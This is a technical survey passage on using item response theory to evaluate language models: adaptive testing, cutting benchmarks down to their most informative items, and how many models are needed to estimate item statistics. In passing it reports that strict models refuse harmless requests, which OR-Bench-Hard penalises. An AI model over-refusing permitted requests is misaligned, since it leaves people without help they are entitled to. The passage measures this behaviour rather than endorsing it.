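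Test builders usually set information targets at only a few abilities, which can leave the test with little information between them. Verstralen and Verhelst (1991), in *The Sample Strategy Of A Test Information Function In Computerized Test Design*, looked for the shortest test with an information of at least 30 at both θ = −1 and θ = 1, using items with difficulties of −1, 0 or 1. When the items had a discrimination of 1, the test needed 153 of them, all with a difficulty of 0. When the discrimination was 8, it needed only four, two at each target. But the four-item test had an information of just 0.086 at θ = 0, which implies a standard error of 3.4.

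This standard error is misleading, because 1/√*I* is an approximation that works for long tests. A test-taker at θ = 0 almost always solves the two easier items and fails the two harder ones, which gives an estimate of exactly 0. Verstralen and Verhelst conclude that a gap in the information curve may even be an advantage if the aim is to sort people into a few classes. Such a gap would be a serious fault in a suite meant to rank similar models, since models at −0.5 and 0.5 would nearly always get the same four results.

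### Adaptive testing

A fixed suite has to serve every model that takes it. An adaptive test chooses each item for the model being tested, using the answers so far. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use this procedure with the three-parameter model:

1. Set the ability estimate to 0 and give the model the item with the closest difficulty.
2. Grade the answer and re-estimate ability from all the answers so far. The estimate is an average over possible abilities, weighted by how well each explains the answers and how common it is expected to be.
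3. Add up the information of the items already given, at the new estimate, and calculate the standard error.
4. Stop if the standard error is below a chosen threshold and the model has answered at least 30 items, or if it has reached the limit of 500.
5. Otherwise, find the five unused items with the most information at the new estimate, pick one of them at random and go back to step 2.

With a pool of items like X and Y, a new model would first get items like X. If it kept solving them, its ability estimate would rise, and once the estimate passed 1.4 the procedure would switch to items like Y. A weak model would never get them. The random choice among five items keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type.

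Good selection can cut the number of items by up to 90% in this case, but there is a limit. A Rasch item never carries more than 0.25 units of information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires at least 45 items even if every difficulty perfectly matches the model's ability. Some evaluators prefer a fixed number of items, which makes the cost predictable but measures some models less precisely than others.

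Adaptive testing also requires item parameters in advance, so a panel of models must first answer the whole pool. Errors in those parameters can lead the procedure to pick the wrong items. The percentage of correct answers is no longer comparable between models, because strong models get harder questions. Only the ability estimates are comparable, and they depend on the theory's assumptions.

### Where AI systems break the assumptions

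The usual models assume that a single ability drives performance on all items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) says this is never quite true but is close enough if one factor dominates. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one factor might dominate because language models all start by learning to predict internet text. There is some support for a dominant factor within single benchmarks. Li and colleagues fitted a one-ability model separately to each of five benchmarks, and by conventional standards the fit was good on two and acceptable on three.

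Assuming a single ability is harder to justify when a suite mixes tasks. In the Rasch and two-parameter models, a more able test-taker is more likely to answer each item correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their totals differ by only seven correct answers on 5,761 items, but OpenBuddy does better on adjective order and Smaug does better on logical deduction. Luo, Jiang and colleagues picked this pair from 1,348 models as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Where they are common, a single θ can't predict which model will do better on a given task.

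One remedy is to give each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a version for models that handle images, with separate visual and textual components. The suite's builder then has to decide which ability to measure precisely, because an item that is informative about one may be useless for another.

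The theory also assumes that answers are independent once ability is known. Among models of equal ability, those that solve one item should be no more likely than the others to solve the next. School tests violate this assumption when several questions share a reading passage, since a reader who misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Summing the items' information then counts the same evidence more than once. *Robust Automated Test Assembly for Testlet-Based Tests* reports that ignoring this dependence overstated the information by 15% at some ability levels.

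Questions that share no text can still violate independence, because some AI models choose certain answers more often, such as the animal names in the bAbI puzzles. Luo and colleagues compare two variants of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. The variants got 109 and 113 right, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. A model therefore tends to get items with the same correct letter right or wrong together. In another pair of models, whose totals differed by 14 answers, removing the estimated size of this effect moved both models hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. The items grouped less strongly when the evaluator scored the text of the options instead of their letters, so part of the problem comes from the scoring method, and a builder can reduce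 it.

Finally, the curves must rise, so that more able models are more likely to answer correctly. The MMLU items on which some stronger groups of models did worse than weaker ones break this assumption. The fitted curve may not show the problem, because many programs allow only positive values of *a* and so can't fit a falling curve. A plot of the groups' success rates still shows it.

Li and colleagues filter out such items before fitting any curves by removing those with a point-biserial correlation below 0.1. They also drop items that more than 95% of models solve. The correlation rule is reasonable for finding faulty items, but it can remove good items that are very hard. An item that only the best of 1,000 models solves has a correlation of about 0.1 if that model's total is three standard deviations above the average. If the model's total is lower, the rule removes the item.

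## Cutting a large benchmark down to its most informative items

Running a full benchmark can be expensive, especially for agents, which work through each task in many steps. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of running one agent on 50 software repairs at $163 and the highest at $1,600. Researchers have therefore tried to build short versions of existing benchmarks. Some want each model to get nearly the same score on the short version as on the full one, while others only want the models to rank in the same order, so they need different items.

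### Reproducing the scores or the order

Suppose a builder can keep only 50 items from a 1,000-item benchmark. Every current model solves the same 600 items, no model solves another 200, and the models disagree on the last 200. Model A solves 120 of those last 200 and model B solves 80, so A scores 72% on the full benchmark and B scores 68%.

If the builder picks 50 at random, the expected scores are still 72% and 68%. But only about ten of the 50 are contested, and the four-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points. If the builder picks all 50 from the contested items, the expected scores are 60% and 40%. Both are far from the full scores, but the gap is now more than twice its standard error, so A will almost certainly come out ahead. (These standard errors assume that A's and B's successes on the contested items are unrelated.)

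The builder can convert a score on the contested items into an estimate of the full score. A solves 60% of the contested items, which implies 600 + 120 = 720 correct answers in the full benchmark, or 72%. Many short benchmarks come with such a conversion, usually a regression or a fitted item response model. It works only if new models perform the same way on the dropped items as the old models did. Suppose a stronger model solves 180 contested items and 100 items that no earlier model solved. It still ranks first, but the conversion gives it 78% when its full score is 88%.

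Ndzomga's results for eight agent benchmarks show the same asymmetry. When Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, predictions from the best short version of each benchmark explained an average of 90% of the variance in full scores. Leaving out all agents with the same scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, reduced this to 65%. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

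### Methods of selection

One approach is to group items that the same models tend to solve and keep one from each group. In the invented matrix in the opening section, models A and C solve items 3 and 4, while B and D fail both. A builder could delete item 4 and count item 3 twice without changing any model's score. Real items rarely match exactly, so software clusters items with similar patterns of success and failure across models. tinyBenchmarks, an influential method from 2024, uses clustering to choose about 100 items per benchmark and an item response model to estimate the score on the full benchmark.

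Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, also use clustering, but they account for which wrong answers models choose. They give each option *k* of a multiple-choice question a plausibility *b*ₖ. A model that doesn't know the answer picks option *k* with probability exp(*b*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*b*) over all options. For a model that knows the answer, the plausibility of the correct option rises by *d*, the item's discrimination. With four equally plausible options and a *d* of 3, a model that doesn't know the answer is right 25% of the time and one that does is right 87% of the time. If one wrong option is a trap, with a plausibility 2 higher than the others, these figures fall to 10% and 68%. *MetaEval* clusters the items by all their parameters and keeps one per cluster. The short set therefore includes some items that discriminate poorly, which makes sense if the goal is to reproduce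 scores.

Other builders choose the items with the most information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of doing this on safety benchmarks, where a safe response counts as correct. The simplest is to sum each item's information over all the models in the panel and keep the items with the highest totals. Another is to build the set one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors.

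The two rules can select very different items. For example, on a panel of ten average models and one leading model at θ = 3, an item like X from the previous section has a total information of about 10, and one like Y about 1.2. The simple rule therefore selects every item like X before any like Y. The second rule selects an item like X first and one like Y second, because after the first item the standard error is 1 for the average models but about 10 for the leader, so there is more to gain from measuring the leader better.

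Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also select items by information but fit the item curves with two neural networks, a method they call PSN-IRT. One network estimates each model's ability, and the other each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and upper limit. Training adjusts both so that the four-parameter formula predicts as well as possible which items each model answers correctly.

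Adaptive methods also select items by how informative they are. Fluid Benchmarking always gives the most informative remaining item and stops after a fixed number of items. Its developers calibrated the items with 102 models and designed the method to track models during training. ATLAS, the procedure from Li and colleagues described in the previous section, is another adaptive method. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested both adaptive and fixed selection on eight safety benchmarks.

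Ndzomga's rule keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which requires no curve fitting. If all tasks discriminate equally well, a task provides half the maximum information at pass rates of about 15% and 85%. Ndzomga chose a narrower band to remove roughly half of the tasks.

All these methods need results from earlier models. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) selects agent tasks without any results, using only the task's text, code and labels. One of its strategies sorts tasks into categories by features such as length, code repository and whether the text contains an error trace, then takes one task from each category in turn. Another has a language model rate several aspects of each task's difficulty and takes the tasks with the highest combined rating.

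### How the researchers tested their selections

A short benchmark may reproduce the full benchmark's results for the models used to select its items but not for other models. It may also do well only because almost any subset of that size would. The table shows how each study dealt with these two problems.

| Study | Models or agents | Held out from selection | Random sets of equal size | What the short set should reproduce |
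|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | over 3,000 | 10%, with the same spread of ability | no, always 100 items | ability, accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 213 | 20%, at random | none | full score |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | none | yes | human preferences |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | up to 192 | 25%, in 20 random splits | yes | full score, order |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 per benchmark | 10 models, in 70 to 100 random splits | yes | order |
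| Ndzomga | 13 to 101 per benchmark | by agent, by scaffold and by date | yes | order, full score |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12 to 101 per benchmark | all, since selection uses no results | yes | full score, or finding failures |

Wang and colleagues compared their method, MetaEval, only with clustering by right and wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, they estimated full scores from 2.5% of the items, about 300, with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. For a model that scores 40%, 300 random items would have an average error of about 2.3 points, so MetaEval probably beats random selection there. On GPQA, using 125 items, simple clustering did slightly better than the basic version of MetaEval, with an error of 2.1 points compared with 2.7.

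### When careful selection beats chance

ATLAS needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, a larger cut than the 90% Li and colleagues report in general. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by 0.157 units of ability on average. The error for 100 random items was 0.240, so ATLAS was more accurate with fewer than half as many items.

The advantage is less clear when Li and colleagues convert the ability estimates into percentages of correct answers. On HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it was 2.3 points for ATLAS with 48 items and 2.1 for the random set. ATLAS still uses fewer items, but it doesn't reproduce percentages much better than a random set about twice as large. One reason is that ATLAS selects discriminating items, which get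 more weight in ability estimates but count the same as any other item in a percentage. A random sample represents the benchmark's full mix of items well.

A carefully chosen fixed set of items can predict scores less accurately than a random one. In the same comparison, 58 items selected by metabench estimated HellaSwag accuracy with an average error of 11.5 points. The error was only 1.9 points with 97 items selected by tinyBenchmarks, even though Li and colleagues found that tinyBenchmarks' item response model fits the data very badly. Good score predictions therefore don't show that a method's estimates of model ability are meaningful.

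Spagliardi and colleagues used random sets of equal size for comparison, which makes the gain easier to see. The table gives the average rank correlation with the full benchmark for ten held-out models. The random column gives results from the better of two scoring methods.

| Safety benchmark | Items used | Adaptive selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
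| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

For ten models, a correlation of 0.91 means that a typical model is about one place from its correct rank, and 0.74 means about two places. Anthropic Red Team, a collection of hostile conversations, shows why small random sets rank models poorly. On it, 67 of the 77 models give safe responses more than 95% of the time. A model at 96% would fail only about two of 51 random prompts, so many models would tie or change places by luck. Adaptive selection concentrates on prompts that distinguish the models from each other.

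The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks as the sets get larger. On AIR-Bench with 38 items, the correlation is 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random selection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same trend. On three of their eight benchmarks, they estimated scores with 18% to 34% less error using ten adaptive items than using ten random ones. With 25 items the reduction was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

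Spagliardi and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of highly discriminating items. A careful method uses them up early, and a larger random set will include some of them anyway. A random sample also has the advantage of no systematic error, so its score gets closer to the full score as the sample grows. A set of unusually discriminating items measures a slightly different mix of skills, and adding more of them doesn't remove that difference. This may partly explain why, on SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection hadn't reached it with 3,000. It probably also mattered that only 19 models were left to fit the curves of more than 11,000 items.

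### Benchmarks that measure several things

Choosing items is harder when a benchmark measures several abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three in their eight safety benchmarks and call them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together, these explain 77% of the variance in the models' results. Strict models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, so they do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. These effects partly cancel in a single average over all items.

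The researchers therefore built a separate 25-item test for each ability. On held-out models, the rank correlations were 0.94 for refusal strictness (against 0.90 for random sets of the same size), 0.83 for truthfulness (against 0.67) and 0.89 for contextual harm (against 0.87). Selecting the items made a large difference for truthfulness and little for the other two. When the researchers put the same number of items into one pooled test of all the benchmarks, its rank correlation with TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

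### Separating the leading models

Unlike the other researchers, Zhou and colleagues wanted a short set of items whose results agreed with human preferences, as measured by two public sites where people compare models' answers. Their pool had 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, and they tested 12 models, including four chosen because they were weak.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. Among the strong models, the full pool had a τ of 0.24. A random 1,000 items did no better, but the 1,000 most informative items reached 0.90. These values are consistent with there being seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. If so, the full pool ranked 13 pairs correctly and the selected items ranked 20 correctly.

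Selecting by discrimination alone failed because the strong models scored almost identically on the 1,000 most discriminating items, far above the weak models. These are steep, easy items like X. The informative items hardly separate weak models from strong ones, but they spread out the strong models, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points on these items, compared with 3.2 on the full pool.

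The human ranking played no part in the selection, so the agreement isn't circular. But the comparison covers only seven models, and their answers had already helped to choose the items. Zhou and colleagues held back some individual answers to check their predictions, but they didn't hold back all of any model's answers. The result suggests that a large pool can contain a much better test of the leading models, but it doesn't show that the same 1,000 items would rank a new model correctly.

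### Short suites for agents

Ndzomga compared the 30–70% band with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks. Greedy selection starts with an empty set and keeps adding the task that most improves the prediction of full scores. Stratified selection takes tasks from every level of difficulty. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the full benchmarks, averaged across the tests on held-out agents.

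| Tasks kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of 30% to 70% | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Stratified by difficulty | 0.875 |
| Greedy | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The easiest tasks do well mainly because many of these benchmarks are hard, so their easiest tasks are often the ones in the middle band. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, the two selections shared only 14% of their tasks, and the middle band did clearly better. Greedy selection probably picks up chance patterns in the panel that don't recur in new agents. The hardest tasks do worst because nearly every agent fails them.

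The band removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks where it was practical. It failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, because only four of the 65 tasks had a middling pass rate. The short set is part of the full benchmark, and Ndzomga used the same runs to score both, so overlap inflates every method's results, as it does item-total correlations. Random sets of equal size overlap just as much, so overlap doesn't explain why the band beats them.

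A builder who selects items at random also draws only one set, which may be much worse than average. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the band had a correlation of 0.92, while random sets averaged 0.81 and the worst had 0.54.

Tasks that are good for ranking agents can be very bad for estimating their scores. Asgari and colleagues adapted Ndzomga's rule by selecting the fifth of each benchmark's tasks with pass rates closest to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of these tasks that an agent solved differed from its full score by a median of 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random tasks. The typical agent solves about 73% of the full benchmark, so tasks that half of the agents fail make it look worse than it is. The adapted rule did worse than random selection on eight of the ten benchmarks. Converting subset scores to the full benchmark's scale, which Ndzomga recommends but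 Asgari and colleagues didn't do, should remove some of this error.

The paper's category strategy had a median error of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. It beat random selection on seven benchmarks and had the lowest error of any strategy on five, but on USACO its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random tasks. The wins are weaker evidence than they seem because the strategy always picks the same tasks, so every agent on a benchmark shares a single selection, which may be lucky. A single random draw also has a smaller error than the average random draw slightly more than half the time. The paper's statistical test treats all 298 combinations of agent and benchmark as separate evidence, although the strategy made only ten selections.

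The evidence for selecting items is stronger when the goal is to find failures. A language model rated several aspects of each task's difficulty in SWE-bench Verified, and the 100 highest-rated tasks exposed a median of 53 failures per agent, compared with about 27 for a random 100. The highest-rated tasks also cost more to run, $80 instead of $45, and gave a score that was wrong by 25.8 points. A developer looking for bugs might accept both drawbacks. Some of the tasks may have been in the rating model's training data, but the overall pattern was similar with GPT-4o mini, an older model whose stated knowledge cutoff predates several of the benchmarks.

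### Models stronger than the panel

None of these studies selected items with one generation of models and tested the selection on a clearly stronger one. Most divided their models at random, so the held-out models had about the same range of ability as the panel. Ndzomga's test by date comes closest. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had results for 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and for 51 more over the next three and a half months. Ndzomga selected tasks with the agents available at each date and tested the selection on the next agent to arrive. The rank correlation was 0.975, but each new agent then joined the panel, so the panel was never far behind the agent being tested. Random sets did as well as the band on this benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.98 over all the tests.

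Item response theory suggests that a larger jump in ability would bring a short suite close to saturation. Suppose a typical agent has a 30% to 70% chance of solving each task in the suite, and the next generation is better by two units of ability. In the Rasch model, the new agents' chances on the same tasks are 76% to 95%. The tasks they have a 30% to 70% chance of solving are ones the old agents had only a 5% to 24% chance of solving, which the builder discarded as too hard.

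Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in capability can make a selection useless, and recommends running the full benchmark when one occurs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their items may not stay informative for future models. An adaptive test works better in these cases as long as its pool still contains hard items, but it can't use an item whose difficulty is unknown. If every model in the panel fails an item, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed all items on which the models' results didn't vary. This was sensible for fitting the curves, but it also removed any item that only a future model could solve.

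Random selection doesn't depend on a panel. If a much stronger model would score 88% on the full benchmark, its expected score on a random sample is also 88%, however weak the earlier models were. A few hundred random items are therefore safer for a first estimate of a new model's score than a set tuned to earlier models. To rank several new models, the builder must have kept the discarded hard items and must find out which of them the new models can solve.

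## How many models it takes to estimate item statistics

The short suites in the previous section depend on estimates of how well each item discriminates, which come from a limited panel of models. School tests usually have far more test-takers than questions. For example, *Uncertainties in the item parameter estimates and robust automated test assembly*, by Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong, used a sample of 41,500 candidates for 150 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. AI benchmarks often have thousands of items but only a few dozen models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted item curves to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam using 29 models.

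With so few models, chance strongly affects each item's statistics. It distorts estimates of discrimination more than estimates of difficulty, and does the most harm when a builder picks the items whose statistics look best.

### Luck among the best-looking items

Suppose a builder tries 1,000 items on 20 models, and every item's true correlation with ability is zero. The measured correlations will still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(20 − 1), or 0.23. A correlation of 0.45 is about two standard deviations above zero, so about 25 of the 1,000 items will reach it by chance. Nearly 100 will pass 0.30, EduArt's threshold for a good item.

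Real pools contain good items too. Suppose the true correlations average 0.3 (standard deviation 0.15), the items' *p* values average 0.5 (standard deviation 0.2), and the builder keeps the 50 items with the highest measured correlations. The table shows roughly what to expect if the models are unrelated to each other. The second and third columns show the expected correlation between the items' statistics from two panels of the same size.

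| Models in the panel | Agreement on difficulty | Agreement on discrimination | Top 50 items, average in this panel | Same 50 items, average on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Items selected using 20 models have an average correlation of 0.72 on those models but only 0.46 on new ones. That is still better than 50 random items, which would average 0.3. When 500 models are used for selection, the average correlation is lower on those models but higher on new ones. Estimates of discrimination need about 140 models to become as consistent as estimates of difficulty are with 20.

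The drop also depends on how selective the builder is. If the builder with 20 models keeps the best 500 items instead of the best 50, the items' average falls only from 0.48 to 0.36. Short suites selected from huge pools are therefore the most exposed to this drop, as are adaptive tests, which search the whole pool for one item at a time.

Test developers knew about this problem long before language models. Veldkamp and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Hambleton and Jones, which found that selecting items based on small samples could overstate a test's information by up to 104%. The standard error is about 1/√*I*, where *I* is the test's information, so with a 104% overstatement the true error is about 1.4 times the reported one.

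Agreement between panels can be higher or lower than in the table, depending on how much the items in a pool differ in quality. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested agreement on real data by splitting about 100 models into two halves and estimating the item parameters separately in each. They reported strong agreement between the two sets of estimates.

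### Items that split the panel perfectly

Small panels cause a further problem for item response models. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits the results better, so the best estimate of the discrimination *a* is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that the estimate does not converge in such cases, and that small panels make them more likely.

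An item that only one model solves perfectly separates stronger models from weaker ones if that model is the strongest. On a panel of 29 models, this would happen for one such item in 29 if the solver were random. The average item in the Humanity's Last Exam analysis had about five solvers, so its discrimination estimate depends on very few successes.

Software can prevent infinite estimates by setting a maximum. In that analysis the maximum was 5, which some items reached, and the median discrimination was 1.49. Peak information is *a*²/4, so an item at the maximum appears to carry 6.25 units, about 11 times as much as the median item. A builder who selects by information would take these items first, although their values partly reflect an arbitrary limit. Squaring also magnifies smaller errors, so if an estimate of *a* is 20% too high, the item's peak information is 44% too high.

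### Testing the estimation tools

With real models, nobody knows an item's true discrimination, so researchers test their software on simulated data. They choose the true values, generate right and wrong answers from them, and check whether the software recovers those values.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, did this under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared two classical tools with two that handle large datasets more easily:

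- Marginal maximum likelihood looks for the item parameters that make the results most probable, averaging over the abilities the models might have.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, so that their spread shows the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximate distribution.
- A neural estimator, of the kind Zhou and colleagues used to select items, trains networks to predict the answers.

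The classical tools could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The scalable ones ran, but their item statistics and even their model rankings could be unreliable when the panel was small or its abilities weren't normally distributed. Abilities in AI panels often cluster. If a panel has 15 weak models, five strong ones and nothing in between, all the strong models are likely to pass an item whose difficulty falls in the gap and all the weak ones are likely to fail it, whether the item's true curve is steep or only moderately steep.

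Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites Jiang and colleagues as showing that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. This finding doesn't establish how many models are enough, which depends on the items, the spread of abilities and how the builder will use the estimates.

More models don't solve every numerical problem either. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) used results from 2,211 models on six benchmarks. A standard program called mirt converged on the two smallest benchmarks (541 and 756 items) but not on the other four (1,192 to 12,032 items). Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to badly conditioned data, such as items that nearly every model gets right or wrong. They left py-irt, a faster program that uses variational inference, out of their tests on real benchmarks because it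 was much less accurate in simulations. Their method avoided the convergence failures and ran at least 41 times faster than the fastest alternative.

### A thousand models from fifty groups

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 openly available models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They then split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the question difficulties separately in each. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.9921, which implies a reliability of about 0.996 for the full panel, so the panel was large enough to make sampling error small.

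This result concerns the difficulty that the table predicts for unrelated models. It doesn't show that discrimination is equally reliable, and many of the models are related. Paquin and Jain found that the 1,000 entries contain only 869 distinct sets of trained weights. These come from 50 combinations of base family and size, since developers often release many modified versions of the same base model.

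Related models may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. For estimating difficulty, a panel of *N* models in equal groups of *m* is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated models, where *ρ* is the correlation between the answers of two models in the same group, beyond what their ability explains. For 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20, this gives 345 if *ρ* is 0.1 and only 95 if it is 0.5. Discrimination suffers in a similar way when related models also have similar abilities. If the strongest ten models in a panel share a base model that memorised an item, the item will seem to discriminate very well.

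Random halves can't reveal this problem because each half contains about ten models from every group of 20, so both halves reproduce the same family patterns and give similar results. Paquin and Jain consider the duplication harmless for their item parameters, but they recompute every statistic that counts models after removing the duplicates. Their view of the item parameters is reasonable if the aim is to describe difficulty for this collection of models. Applying the values to a new family would require checking whether they hold when each family is kept entirely in one half.

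The stability checks in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* have a similar weakness. When the paper left out all 27 Qwen models, the discrimination values correlated at 0.99 with those from the full panel of 122. But the other 95 models contributed to both sets of values, so a high correlation was almost inevitable. The check does show that Qwen models alone didn't determine the results. The paper cautions that shared training data and ancestry can make models dependent, and that its checks don't establish independence.

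### Priors and fixed discrimination

A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which parameter values are plausible. It pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, more strongly when there is less data. In the table's example with 20 models, a good prior would reduce the selected items' average from 0.72 to about 0.46, the average that new models would give. A prior also keeps the estimated discrimination finite for an item that splits the models perfectly.

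However, a prior changes the selection only if some estimates are less certain than others. If every item has the same amount of error, the prior shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The builder would still choose the same 50 items, but with a more realistic view of their quality.

A prior can also overwhelm the data. Dhar and colleagues, with about 100 models, found that variational inference let the prior dominate in the two- and three-parameter models, so they switched methods. Paquin and Jain had answers from 1,000 models, which clearly outweighed their prior: it gave difficulties a standard deviation of 1, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.24. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* fitted a two-parameter model for ProofGrid, its suite of 15 proof tasks, with only 24 models. With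 so few models, any prior or similar constraint strongly influences the discrimination estimates.

A more drastic remedy is the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. Dhar and colleagues tested whether estimating discrimination helps to select items. They used 80% of the models to select half of the items in each language and subject of Global MMLU, a translated set of questions in seven languages. They then compared how the short and full sets ranked the other 20% of the models. The median rank correlation was 0.932 when they selected items using only the difficulties from the two-parameter model, and 0.831 when they also used discrimination.

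Luck probably explains only part of this loss. On the models used for selection, adding discrimination had already reduced the correlation from 0.932 to 0.878, so the highly discriminating items probably also measured a different mix of skills. On a set of translated mathematics problems, the drop for held-out models was much smaller, from 0.970 to 0.953.

The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally, which isn't always realistic. Bulut found that a two-parameter model fitted SWE-bench Verified better, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. Each run had attempted all 500 tasks, so the weight of any single task hardly mattered. This is a good reason to use the simpler model for ranking on a full benchmark, but the choice of model may still matter when selecting 20 tasks.

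With uncertainty estimates, a builder could at least see which item statistics are unreliable. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds them to the neural method of Zhou and colleagues, which gives only single values. It treats ability and difficulty as uncertain but has to hold discrimination fixed to get well-calibrated results. It therefore leaves out the uncertainty about discrimination, which a builder needs to know when selecting items by information.

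### Getting more from each answer

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of models required by recording the probability each model gave to every option in a multiple-choice question, rather than just whether it answered correctly. If a model gives the correct answer 45% and a tempting wrong one 40%, those probabilities provide more evidence than a score of zero or one. On average, knowing which wrong option a model prefers doubled an item's information about ability.

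Fei and colleagues estimated item parameters from panels of different sizes and tested how well the parameters predicted other models' correct answers. Their method, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, had the lowest error at every panel size and gave useful parameters with only five models. Methods that used only whether each answer was right or wrong became unstable on small panels. But the evaluator needs access to the option probabilities, which some developers reveal only in part. Fei and colleagues also turned off the models' written reasoning and read the probabilities at the first word of the answer. The method doesn't apply to software repairs or written proofs, which have no fixed options.

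### Holding out models and families

A builder can measure how much the selected items' statistics are due to luck by selecting the items with some models and recalculating the statistics with others. Selection doesn't bias the second set of values, as long as the builder doesn't use them to choose items again. But if the builder holds out ten models from a panel of 40, only 30 remain for selection, so both steps become noisier.

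The held-out models should also be unrelated to the models used to choose the items. If one version of a base model is used to choose items and another to check them, both may share the quirk that made an item look good. Holding out whole families is a stricter test. Similarly, Ndzomga's predictions became much less accurate when all agents with the same scaffold were held out.

Agent benchmarks make such a separation difficult. Bulut analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified that used 111 models and 65 scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, accounted for 39 runs, and 93 of the models appeared in only one scaffold. Removing a model's family may therefore also remove most of the evidence about a scaffold. Only 35 runs remained when Bulut limited the data to models that were run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that were run with at least two models.

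### Simulating from the fitted model

According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues advise builders to simulate data from their own fitted model. The builder treats the estimated parameters as true, generates a response matrix of the same size as the real one, fits the model to it and compares the new estimates with the old. This shows whether the builder could recover the parameters from the available panel if all the theory's assumptions held.

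Bulut ran 160 simulations of leaderboards with 15 models and six scaffolds, in which only 30% or 60% of the possible combinations had results. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. The effects of the scaffolds were harder to recover, with an average correlation of 0.57 in the least favourable setting. More runs improved predictions for combinations that nobody had run, but more tasks helped little. Bulut's statistical model gives all tasks the same discrimination, so these results don't show whether discrimination can be recovered from so few runs.

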